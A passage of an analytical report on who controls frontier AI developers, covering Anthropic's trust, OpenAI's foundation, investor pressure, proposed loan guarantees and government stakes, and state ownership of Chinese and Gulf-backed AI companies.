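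Suppose instead that Amodei wants to release the model and the trust's four directors want to wait. They could outvote the other three and even dismiss him. But if the founders and most employees supported him, they could overrule the trust, as OpenAI's staff and Microsoft defeated OpenAI's board. Anthropic's rules therefore protect a delay very well if the founders want it, but much less well if the founders and employees want to release the model, which may be more likely at a company in a race.

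### OpenAI's profit cap and its foundation

OpenAI originally tried to limit investors' returns as well as their power. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they invested, and later investors had lower limits.

A cap on returns could make investors more cautious. Suppose a careful plan is certain to return 20 times an investor's money, while a reckless plan has a 5 percent chance of returning 1,000 times and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan returns 50 times the money on average, so an investor who cares only about the average prefers it. With a cap of 100 times, it returns 5 times on average, and the same investor prefers the careful plan. But the cap doesn't affect a choice between launching now for a return of 10 times and launching later for 8, because both returns are below the cap. Most commercial disputes about safety testing are closer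 to this choice, so the cap probably did little to protect testing.

The cap also became an obstacle to raising money. In 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. SoftBank had this leverage without controlling OpenAI's board. In October OpenAI removed the cap.

OpenAI's first plan for this restructuring, announced in December 2024, would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both could have challenged the plan without owning shares, because state attorneys general can go to court to keep a charity's assets devoted to the charity's purpose.

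In the final arrangement, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the company. OpenAI agreed to this in a memorandum it signed with California's attorney general. Stokel-Walker reports that the memorandum also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee stop a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety standards.

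Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, announced terms for OpenAI that include a stricter duty than the one in public benefit law. On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. They are therefore not supposed to weigh the cost to investors of delaying a model over safety, as Anthropic's directors must.

Investors who wanted OpenAI to release a delayed model would start with its chief executive, Sam Altman. Under the company's safety framework, an internal group advises on a model's risks, but Altman or someone he chooses decides whether it is safe enough to release. Investors cannot elect anyone to overrule him if he refuses, and even if he agrees with them, the safety committee can still stop the release without first replacing a director. On paper, this is a more direct safeguard than any that Anthropic's trust has.

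The committee is vulnerable because it belongs to the foundation's board, and many members of that board also sit on the company's board. A board can normally change the membership of its committees at a single meeting. If most of the foundation's directors wanted the release badly enough, they might be able to replace a resistant committee within days. They would then have to explain the change to two attorneys general, who are entitled to notice of major governance changes.

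OpenAI has partly separated the two boards. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board but may attend the company's board meetings. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and observes the company's board without a vote. But the foundation also has a financial interest in the company moving quickly. Its 26 percent stake would be worth about $325 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, all of it available for charity. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

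OpenAI's agreements with the two states' elected attorneys general give voters an indirect say that they lack at Anthropic. The agreements also give state officials leverage over a company that the states do not fund. An attorney general running for higher office might use that leverage to win a fight that has little to do with safety, or might decide not to confront a large local employer. The terms may also change. In June, Fortune raised the possibility that OpenAI would ask to modify the agreement.

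### Founder control without a safety purpose

Voting rules like these are common in technology companies that have no safety mission. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg. Zuckerberg holds his majority of Meta's votes with less than 15 percent of its shares, Weinberg reports. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a little over half the votes because their shares carry ten votes each.

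Either company could delay a model for years without losing a shareholder vote. But neither has a legal duty to weigh public safety against profit, or a separate body whose job is to raise the question. In 2024 a Delaware judge dismissed a lawsuit by a Meta shareholder who argued that directors should consider the harm Meta's products might do to investors' other holdings. The judge held that directors of an ordinary company serve shareholders as owners of that company, not of the whole economy. A pension fund that wants Meta to be careful for the sake of the fund's other investments therefore lacks the votes to require it and has little legal basis to sue.

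DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for more legal independence, partly because its leaders thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. Google could refuse because it owned DeepMind and paid its bills.

| | Who elects the directors | Who could stop a release that executives want | What directors must weigh |
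| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The trust (four) and the founders (three) | The board, if the trust's four directors agree | Profit, the people affected and the public benefit |
| OpenAI | The foundation | The foundation's safety committee, or the board | On safety, the mission alone |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, in practice | Zuckerberg | The interests of Meta's shareholders |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they vote together | The board | The interests of Alphabet's shareholders |

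Founder control protects a founder's decisions from investors, whether or not those decisions favor safety. No investor could overrule Zuckerberg if he decided to release a model, or to withhold it as too dangerous. Anthropic's founders have similar protection, but the trust can outvote their directors. How effective that check is depends on the trustees.

### Who can remove the trustees?

Nobody outside Anthropic can vote a trustee out. The founders helped choose the first trustees, who then chose others, and when a trustee's one-year term ends, the remaining trustees decide whether that trustee stays. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic also uses a Nasdaq exemption for companies controlled by a single owner or group. According to KSL, this allows Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, to sit on the board's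 nominations and governance committee, which would otherwise consist of independent directors.

A fair argument for keeping this power away from investors is that someone has to make the final decision, and a group that investors could remove would offer little protection from them. Trustees without shares also seem a better choice than a founder whose 240 million shares were worth $20 billion at the listing price. But neither point is a reason for the trustees to answer only to one another. A court, a public authority or a group of outside scientists could choose one of the five trustees without giving investors any influence.

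The trustees' expertise is another concern. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. None of the four trustees in October was known mainly for work on the safety of AI systems. Christiano, one of the original trustees, left in 2024 to work for the US government's AI safety institute and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Experience of central banking and global health is useful for judging what AI does to society, but less so for deciding whether a test for hidden behaviour is any good.

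Trustees also learn about dangerous models largely from the company they oversee. Weinberg reports that they often attend board meetings and advise on safety and policy. Anthropic must warn them before certain major steps, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But executives prepare the papers and choose which test results to emphasise. Toner's complaint about OpenAI matters here too, because directors cannot use their powers to fix a problem they do not know about.

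Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) shows the same dependence. The company assesses its own progress over about fifteen pages, and the trust adds about two pages of commentary. The trustees would be in a stronger position if they had their own technical staff and a right to test models without asking management. Outside evaluators already inspect some models and could report to the trustees directly.

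According to Fortune, a Harvard paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter identifies only three companies that give somebody the power to override investors for the sake of a mission: Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company, which continued the sales.

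That board could announce a decision, but Unilever owned the business and could sell part of it. Anthropic's trust is stronger because the directors it appoints help run the whole company, and no parent company can sell a division without their knowledge. Three companies are too few to establish how often such arrangements fail, and only two of them make AI.

### Pressure without a vote

Investors without votes cannot remove directors, but they can sell their shares, and a lower share price makes new capital more expensive. Lichtenberg's figures imply that Anthropic has about 17 billion shares. To raise $50 billion at $83 a share, it would have to sell about 600 million new shares, or 3.6 percent of the existing total. If a delayed model halved the price, the company would have to sell twice as many. The founders would keep their 50.1 percent of the vote either way, but they and every other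 shareholder would own a smaller part of the company. The lower price would also reduce the value of staff pay, much of which is in shares, and some employees might leave for a competitor whose share price was rising.

Meta's experience in 2022 gives some idea of how strong investor pressure can be. Its shares lost almost two-thirds of their value that year, partly because investors disliked its spending on virtual reality. In October the investment firm Altimeter published a letter asking Zuckerberg to cut staff costs by at least a fifth and limit virtual-reality spending to $5 billion a year. Zuckerberg could have ignored it, but in November he cut 11,000 jobs, about 13 percent of the staff, and he made more cuts in 2023. Falling advertising revenue would have forced some savings anyway, so the letter was only part of the reason. He also kept spending far more than $5 billion a year on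 virtual reality. He seems to have given investors what they wanted except on the project he cared about most.

A founder who cares as much about safety could presumably do the same, at least while the company has enough cash. Meta was still profitable in 2022 and did not need to sell new shares. Anthropic has enough cash to survive a six-month delay even if investors were furious. A two-year delay would be harder to survive, because its computing bills would continue while rivals took its customers.

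Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Investors who paid less because they expected the company to sacrifice some profit have little reason to complain when it does. The discount cannot have been very large, though, since investors still valued Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion. Perhaps they trusted the founders to make the right sacrifices, or they may not have expected many.

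Weak voting rights do not seem to have hurt investors. Ritter calculates that since 1980, technology companies with several classes of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years of trading, while those with one class have fallen slightly behind. Founder control may not be the cause, because founders of the most promising companies can demand the best terms. Still, this record makes it easier for a developer to ask investors to give up their votes, as long as they expect the company to grow. Investors may be less patient with a developer that stops for a year to test its models.

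## What would loan guarantees or a government shareholding change?

A developer that runs short of investors willing to wait for a return could ask its government to guarantee its loans, which would make lending to it safer. OpenAI's finance chief seemed to ask for this in an interview in November 2025, and the reaction was so hostile that the company disowned the idea within a day.

### What OpenAI asked for

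On 27 October, nine days before the interview, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer had sent the White House's science and technology office eleven pages of proposals for building more power plants, factories and data centres (Lehane, 2025).

The proposal worth most to OpenAI was probably the extension of a tax credit. The government refunds 35 percent of what companies spend on American chip factories, and Lehane wanted Congress to extend this to AI data centres, AI servers, electrical grid equipment and the chip industry's suppliers. He wrote that OpenAI's Stargate data centres would involve over $400 billion of investment in three years. If all of that had qualified, the credit would have been worth about $140 billion. Much of the money would have gone to OpenAI's landlords, but they could then have charged OpenAI less.

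Lehane also asked for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" for companies that make transformers, cables and other grid equipment, or that produce copper, aluminium, special steel, rare earths and materials for chips. OpenAI would have benefited indirectly, since buyers were often waiting more than two years for grid equipment. He did not ask the government to guarantee the debts of OpenAI or its data centres.

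In the same letter, he suggested that developers who work with CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, should be protected from state laws on frontier AI safety. A company that wants subsidies and lighter regulation from the same officials has two reasons to please them.

OpenAI had asked for more on other occasions. In May, OpenAI (2025) urged the government to provide "capital and credit enhancement" for AI infrastructure. Credit enhancement is anything that makes lenders more confident of being repaid, such as a loan guarantee. In September, OpenAI recommended federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips, according to PYMNTS's summary of a Bloomberg report.

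On 5 November Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal interviewer that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance chips for data centres. She confirmed that she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, but later said that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", as quoted by Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate banking committee. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, promised "no federal bailout of AI". He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would replace it.

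Altman's denial fits the October letter, but it is hard to reconcile with Friar's interview or the September recommendation. His denial also left out the tax credit, which would cost taxpayers money whether or not OpenAI got into financial trouble.

Warren thought the denials did not rule out enough. In a November letter to Sacks, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she asked whether officials had plans for an "explicit or implicit backstop". She also wrote that OpenAI wanted guarantees that could prop up its data centres, which was an overstatement, since Lehane had proposed guarantees for manufacturers. Sacks had not replied by 28 January, when she wrote to Altman as well. She estimated that OpenAI's revenue could fall $300 billion short of the $1.4 trillion it had committed to spend over eight years. That figure is very rough, because it leaves out revenue from 2026 and 2027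 and assumes that OpenAI could spend all its later revenue on these commitments. She asked better questions about how much a guarantee would lower OpenAI's interest costs and whether the company would share the gains with the public.

An implicit backstop needs no law or contract. Before 2008, investors lent cheaply to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac because they expected the government to rescue them, even though the companies' securities carried a notice that the government did not guarantee them. The government did rescue the companies in September 2008. If lenders decide that OpenAI is too important to fail, they may lend to it more cheaply whatever Sacks says. His point about five developers is a good reason not to rescue any one of them, but it is less reassuring if several cut their spending at once, because the companies that borrowed to build their data centres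 would then all be in trouble at the same time.

### How a guarantee rewards a gamble

Like insurance, a guarantee can create moral hazard because someone else bears part of the loss. Suppose a company with no money of its own borrows 100 for a project, and lenders need to recover 104 on average. Project A returns 115 for certain. Project B returns 160 with probability 0.6 and 40 otherwise, an average of 112, so B is the worse project.

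If the lenders can see which project the company chooses, they ask for 104 for project A, and the owners keep 11. With project B they will receive only 40 if it fails, so they have to ask for more if it succeeds. The amount D that they need satisfies

0.6 × D + 0.4 × 40 = 104

which gives D = 146.67. The owners then keep 13.33 if B succeeds and nothing if it fails, or 8 on average. They choose A.

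If the government guarantees the loan, the lenders get 104 whatever happens, so they ask for 104 whichever project the owners choose. Project A still gives the owners 11, but B now gives them 0.6 × (160 − 104) = 33.6 on average, so they choose B. If B fails, the government pays the missing 64, which costs taxpayers an average of 0.4 × 64 = 25.6 across both outcomes.

| | Owners' average profit | Taxpayers' average loss |
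| --- | --- | --- |
| Project A, no guarantee | 11 | 0 |
| Project B, no guarantee | 8 | 0 |
| Project A, with guarantee | 11 | 0 |
| Project B, with guarantee | 33.6 | 25.6 |

Ordinary loans have some of the same problem. If a company borrowed at the price for A and secretly switched to B, its owners would also make 33.6, and the lenders would bear the loss. Lenders therefore inspect projects and write restrictions into their contracts. A full guarantee removes their reason to do this, so the government has to inspect the projects instead.

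A fee that depends on the risk can solve the problem. Suppose the owners pay the government its average loss from their own money, which is nothing for A and 25.6 for B. They are left with 11 from A and 8 from B, so they choose A again. A flat fee of 15 would make matters worse. Owners who chose A would lose 4, while owners who chose B would still gain 18.6, so only owners who planned to choose B would apply. Since 1990 US agencies have had to estimate the average loss on their guarantees and budget for it, and some programmes charge that cost to the borrower. But officials have little experience to draw on when estimating the loss on a building full of AI chips that may be obsolete in five years.

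The government can also cover only part of the lenders' shortfall. If it paid half, lenders who knew about B would ask for 120, and B would still give the owners 24. Requiring owners to risk their own money works better, but in this example they would have to put up more than half of the project's cost. With 55 of their own and 45 borrowed, they would get back 68.2 from A and 67.9 from B. The Energy Department's main guarantee programme allows loans of up to 80 percent of a project's cost, which would leave B more attractive to the owners. The most direct condition is a contract that forbids B, but it works only if officials can tell the two projects apart.

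Taking a share of the profits compensates taxpayers, but the owners are still tempted to choose B. If the government took a tenth of their profit, the owners would get 9.9 from A and about 30.2 from B. The government would need about three-quarters of the profit from B to cover its average loss.

People still ask for a government shareholding because guarantees can look one-sided. The Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a solar-panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011, and lent $465 million to the carmaker Tesla, which repaid it early, in 2013. Taxpayers bore the loss on Solyndra but earned only interest on the Tesla loan, because the early repayment cancelled the government's option to buy shares.

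### Safety conditions and political ones

A financially risky project can be safer for the public than a financially sound one. Project A could be a fully rented data centre that trains a model capable of helping someone build a biological weapon, and project B could be an unproven cooling system that endangers nobody. In that case, a guarantee that led the company to choose B over A would waste public money but make the public safer.

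Cheaper borrowing could also ease the pressure on a developer to release a model before testing is finished. But lenders who fear that an accident could bankrupt a developer have a reason to charge it more or to ask about its precautions, and a guarantee removes that reason. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

A government could make its guarantee conditional on safety tests, or on the developer allowing "all lawful uses" of its models. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic, which gives an idea of how much a developer might have to lose. If Anthropic issued all of the notes and a guarantee cut the interest rate from 9 percent to 5, Anthropic would save about $420 million a quarter, 17 times what the Pentagon contract was worth to it. The government could not normally withdraw a guarantee from existing debt, but it could refuse to guarantee the next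 loan, and a developer that keeps expanding will want to borrow again.

Lenders can have more power than shareholders when a company needs loans to survive. In March 2009 the US government made General Motors' chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign when it had lent the company money but did not yet own any of its shares.

The government would also depend on the developer. Officials who had guaranteed tens of billions of dollars of the developer's debt would not want to fine it heavily or stop it from selling its best model. American regulators have similarly been less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals than private ones.

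### The government's stake in Intel

Shares, unlike a guarantee, let taxpayers gain if a company does well. The main American precedent is Intel, a struggling chipmaker in which the government took a stake of about 10 percent for $8.9 billion in August 2025. Two weeks earlier, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign, but Tan kept his job. Under the terms Intel announced, the government received no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

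The government funded its stake in Intel with unspent chip subsidies from the Biden years, so it did not need new money from Congress, according to Patterson and Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Mallaby recalled a New York Times report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had phoned technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to ask them to consider Intel when they needed chips. By then Intel's shares had risen almost 400 percent, far more than an index of chip companies.

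So the government greatly helped Intel even though it had agreed not to run the company. Other chipmakers might find it hard to compete when the government both promotes Intel to customers and sets tariffs and export rules. Taxpayers have gained only on paper, since Intel pays no dividend and Mallaby doubts that the government will sell. It is unclear how much of that gain came from Lutnick's calls and how much from demand for chips.

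The Council has counted 30 such investments, including Intel, since Trump returned to office. Together they are worth $26.7 billion. An unresolved lawsuit argues that the government needs permission from Congress to own part of a listed company. A House bill would provide a legal framework for the existing stakes.

The government can also hold power over a company without sharing its profits. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) notes that the government received a "golden share" in US Steel, with special governance rights, as a condition of approving the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after Commerce Secretary Lutnick threatened to use those rights. The government had justified the golden share on national security grounds, but its first known use was to protect local jobs.

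### The proposals of 2026

Deutscher (2026) reports in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that officials had discussed a stake in OpenAI with Altman for more than a year before the idea became public in June 2026. On 5 June Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the companies. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Later that month he said the stakes would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Trump was discussing voluntary deals, and he did not say how large the stakes would be or who would manage them.

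Senator Bernie Sanders wants to make the transfer compulsory. Under his bill, AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax of 50 percent of their stock to a public fund, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies such as Google would have to separate their AI businesses so that only those businesses were taxed. The president would appoint the fund's seven board members and the Senate would confirm them. The fund would have voting shares and seats on the companies' boards. It could not sell its shares or use its money to bail out AI companies.

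Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the shares' average value each year on public payments and services. Sanders expected this to provide about $1,000 per person at first. Providing that for about 340 million people would require a fund worth $6.8 trillion, and so AI businesses worth twice as much. OpenAI and Anthropic are together worth about $2.65 trillion at their latest valuations. A fund holding half of that would provide about $195 per person, so Sanders's estimate depends heavily on the AI businesses of other technology companies.

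With sales banned, the money would have to come from dividends. To pay out 5 percent of its market value, Anthropic would need about $70 billion a year, half for the fund and half for its other shareholders. That is slightly more than its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

OpenAI had suggested a public wealth fund in April. On 2 July the Financial Times reported that the company was in early talks about giving the government 5 percent of its shares, and that it wanted other leading developers to do the same. The stake was then worth $42.6 billion, according to *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), a CNN report published by NBC Palm Springs. OpenAI modeled its proposal on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend.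 If OpenAI and Anthropic each gave 5 percent of its shares at its latest valuation, and the fund paid out 5 percent of its value annually, each American would get about $20 a year.

The White House had recently asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government approved, and the government had just lifted export controls that had delayed Anthropic's models. A developer may sincerely want to give the government shares, but it is hard to judge how voluntary the gift is when the government can delay the developer's next product.

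Anthropic has been less enthusiastic about government shareholding. In June, Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) described the company as "sitting it out". That month Amodei wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, governments could pay people an income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. He also mentioned "universal capital accounts", which would give everyone some investments. Anthropic therefore supports sharing the wealth from AI, but has not publicly offered the government any of its shares.

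None of these plans seems to have become law or a signed deal by early December 2026. In late August, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reported that the White House had released no details of its discussions as of July. All the buyers in the private share sale that accompanied Anthropic's November listing were companies. Sanders's bill had little chance in a Republican Congress and will lapse when that Congress ends in early January. If a later Congress passed it, companies or their shareholders might argue that it took their property without the compensation the Constitution requires.

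### Votes, profits and who manages the shares

| | Regulation | Favouritism among developers | The public's share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voting shares held by a government department | With enough votes, officials could stop a release from inside the company, but they might also protect a company they help to run | Strong if the government owns part of only some developers | Dividends and any rise in value, unless officials use their votes for other aims |
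| Non-voting shares held by a department | No new control, but officials still want the share price to rise | Just as strong, since contracts and licences need no votes | The same for each share |
| A fund at arm's length | Officials who regulate do not manage the shares or get credit for their returns | Weakest if the fund owns the same fraction of every developer | The same for each share, with payments set by law |

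Voting rights would hardly matter with a 5 percent stake, because OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's founders and trust would still choose the directors. The government would have to get any influence in another way, as it did at Intel.

At 50 percent, the fund's votes could give it great influence over a company. Sanders sees this as the main advantage of his plan and wants the public to be able "to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. If the fund could choose enough directors, it could stop a dangerous release without waiting for a new law. It could also have settled Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon by electing directors who would accept "all lawful uses". The president would appoint the fund's board, so the board's independence would depend on how easily a president could dismiss its members. If dismissal were easy, a president who wanted to misuse AI could use the fund's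 votes to help do it.

Critics also worry about competition. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, warns in *AI* that government directors at competing developers would manage the whole industry together. US antitrust law generally bars one person from being a director of two competing companies, to prevent such coordination. The Forum is probably right that prices would rise and new products would come more slowly. But common ownership has an advantage for safety. In the earlier example of two developers and one safety test, an owner with equal stakes in both wanted both to test, and Sanders's fund might have enough votes to insist on it.

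The Forum expects developers with government shareholders to lobby for rules that keep out newcomers. It also thinks customers might choose an AI tool for the supplier's connections at the White House. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objected that the government would have an incentive to keep the companies from ever failing. That would make a shareholding an implicit guarantee, and lenders might charge the companies less interest because of it. The CFA Institute (2026), an association of investment professionals, has already told analysts that government stakes alter the "downside risk" of AI supply-chain companies.

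Mallaby suspects that OpenAI wants this. He thinks the company is short of money, and that investors would take a government stake as a sign that officials will find it customers and keep it from failing. Patterson disagreed, pointing out that OpenAI had plenty of access to capital. The disappointing funding round that autumn gives Mallaby's view some support, although investors were still offering OpenAI billions. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that both OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit.

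Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. A stake that size would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow, but it already has one because it takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax. A 5 percent stake would entitle it to another 4 percent or so of pre-tax profit, so it would barely change the government's financial interest in the industry as a whole.

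Unlike a shareholding, the tax gives officials no reason to prefer one developer to another. If a customer leaves Anthropic for OpenAI, the Treasury can tax the profit at either company. If the government owned 5 percent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would gain from the customer's move. The government is fighting Anthropic in court, and it would then own part of Anthropic's main competitor. OpenAI's suggestion that every leading developer contribute 5 percent would mostly avoid this, but only if they all agreed. Smaller developers outside the arrangement would still compete with companies that the government partly owned.

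Higher taxes on AI profits, as Amodei suggested, would raise money without making officials part-owners of any developer. But a company that reinvests all its earnings may pay little tax for years while its shareholders become very rich. Owning shares would give the public part of that gain from the start. Supporters of public ownership think this matters because wealth is already concentrated. By Mallaby's figures, the richest 1 percent of Americans own nearly a third of the country's wealth and the poorer half own 2.5 percent. If AI replaces workers, more income will go to whoever owns the AI.

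A fund at arm's length could give the public some of that income with the least risk to regulation. Congress set up a similar trust in 2001 to invest railroad workers' pension money, partly in shares. Railroad unions and employers each choose three of its seven trustees, and those six choose the seventh, so the president appoints none. An AI fund could have trustees from outside the government, hold equal stakes in all large developers, and either give up its votes or publish how it used them. Its holdings would still be very risky. Alaska's fund spreads its oil money across many industries, whereas a fund holding only AI shares would lose value just when an AI crash had reduced tax revenue and put people out of work.

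The American Action Forum points out that Congress would at least have to pass a law creating such a fund, choose an agency to receive the shares, and decide how to invest and spend the proceeds. Mallaby would like any law on government stakes to prevent conflicts of interest, such as deals that help a president's friends or family. Patterson replied that a similar provision in a cryptocurrency bill, aimed at the holdings of the president, the president's family and members of Congress, had completely stalled that bill.

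## How do state-backed and publicly built AI projects behave?

The US government has so far only talked about owning part of its frontier developers. China, France and several Gulf states already hold shares in AI developers, and two Swiss public universities have built their own model. How much control these governments get depends little on how much they pay.

### State money at DeepSeek and Zhipu

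DeepSeek began without state money. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023, and his hedge fund, High-Flyer, was its only funder until 2026, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). By then, compute and staff cost more than High-Flyer's profits could cover.

In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, led the round with 20 billion yuan (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). Some investors had expected the "Big Fund", a state fund for the chip industry, to lead it. A different state investor, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, put in 1 billion yuan, or 2 percent of the round (Read, *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*). That fund owns 0.28 percent of DeepSeek,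 according to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese ownership records.

The state fund's tiny stake came with unusual rights. The other outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They have no vote, and they cannot sell for five years. The state fund invested directly, kept its vote and can sell at any time, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, which repeats a report that Reuters could not verify. Liang held 81.6 percent, so the fund could never outvote him, but DeepSeek still made an exception for the state that it refused to Tencent, which invested ten times as much. Liang may have wanted the government's goodwill, or he may have felt unable to refuse.

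More state money followed in October, when DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion from investors that included "some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions", according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that registration records list China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-controlled phone companies, among the investors. China Mobile supplied about 7.7 percent of the money in a partnership that owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. That gives China Mobile an indirect stake of about 1.3 percent, nearly five times the national fund's stake in the summer. DeepSeek has not disclosed the terms, so it is unclear whether these investors can vote. If nobody sold shares, Liang still owns about two-thirds of the company.

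Zhipu, which also uses the name Z.ai, has had state investors for much longer. It grew out of Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing, in 2019. According to DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO*, Zhipu raised 3 billion yuan in the first seven months of 2025 through five deals, all with investors linked to local governments in Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu, Beijing and Shanghai. Chinese cities compete to attract promising companies, so these investors may have cared more about local offices and jobs than about how Zhipu tests its models. Each city also has less leverage than one ministry would, because Zhipu could lose any one city's funding and still operate.

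After Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, government bodies held 4.9 percent of the company, Tsinghua held 3.5 percent, and a group of eight shareholders acting together held 30.2 percent. The government figure probably excludes some state-owned investment companies. Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) put Zhipu's valuation at just over 20 billion yuan. At that valuation, 3 billion yuan would have bought more than a tenth of the company.

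State ownership can also be hard to see. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, has no government body among its thirteen direct shareholders. But WireScreen traced each shareholder's own investors and found that eighteen government bodies indirectly hold a combined 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company. The national pension fund has the largest stake, at 7.4 percent. The combined stake is bigger than the one government bodies hold in Zhipu, but it probably gives them less influence, because the managers of the intermediate funds normally cast the votes.

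### Chinese rules apply whoever owns the company

The Chinese government can direct AI developers through regulation, without owning shares in them. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to ensure that its output upholds "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A 2024 technical standard sets out some of the testing. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it should answer. Most of the risks the standard lists concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing, rather than weapons or loss of control.

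DeepSeek had to follow these rules when a hedge fund provided all its funding, and so did Zhipu, which had five cities as investors. Zhipu's prospectus warned investors about the burden of complying with six Chinese AI regulations, according to The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations*.

Officials also influenced DeepSeek informally before the state owned any of it. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. The Financial Times reported that August that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei instead of Nvidia's, and that technical problems then delayed the model. DeepSeek was financially independent at the time, with a single private owner and no outside investors. But it could hardly have sued its government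 as Anthropic did, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party.

State ties can also cause developers trouble abroad. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, saying the company had helped modernise China's military. Zhipu disputed this. Private ownership gives only partial protection. In June 2026 the US Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu, both listed companies with private founders, to its list of Chinese military companies.

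### Gulf states as shareholders

The Gulf monarchies have invested in all three large American start-ups, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. MGX, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, owned shares in all of them, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Doubles Down on AI* describes MGX's role at OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) covers the Qatari investment in Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) covers the Saudi and Omani investments in xAI.

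| Developer | Known investments by Gulf states |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | MGX invested at a valuation of $300 billion, then co-led the $122 billion round of 2026 |
| Anthropic | The Qatar Investment Authority was a "significant" investor in the $13 billion round of September 2025; MGX joined the $30 billion and $65 billion rounds of 2026 |
| xAI | The Qatari and Omani funds invested in December 2024; MGX invested too; Saudi Arabia's Humain put in $3 billion in early 2026 and now holds SpaceX shares instead |

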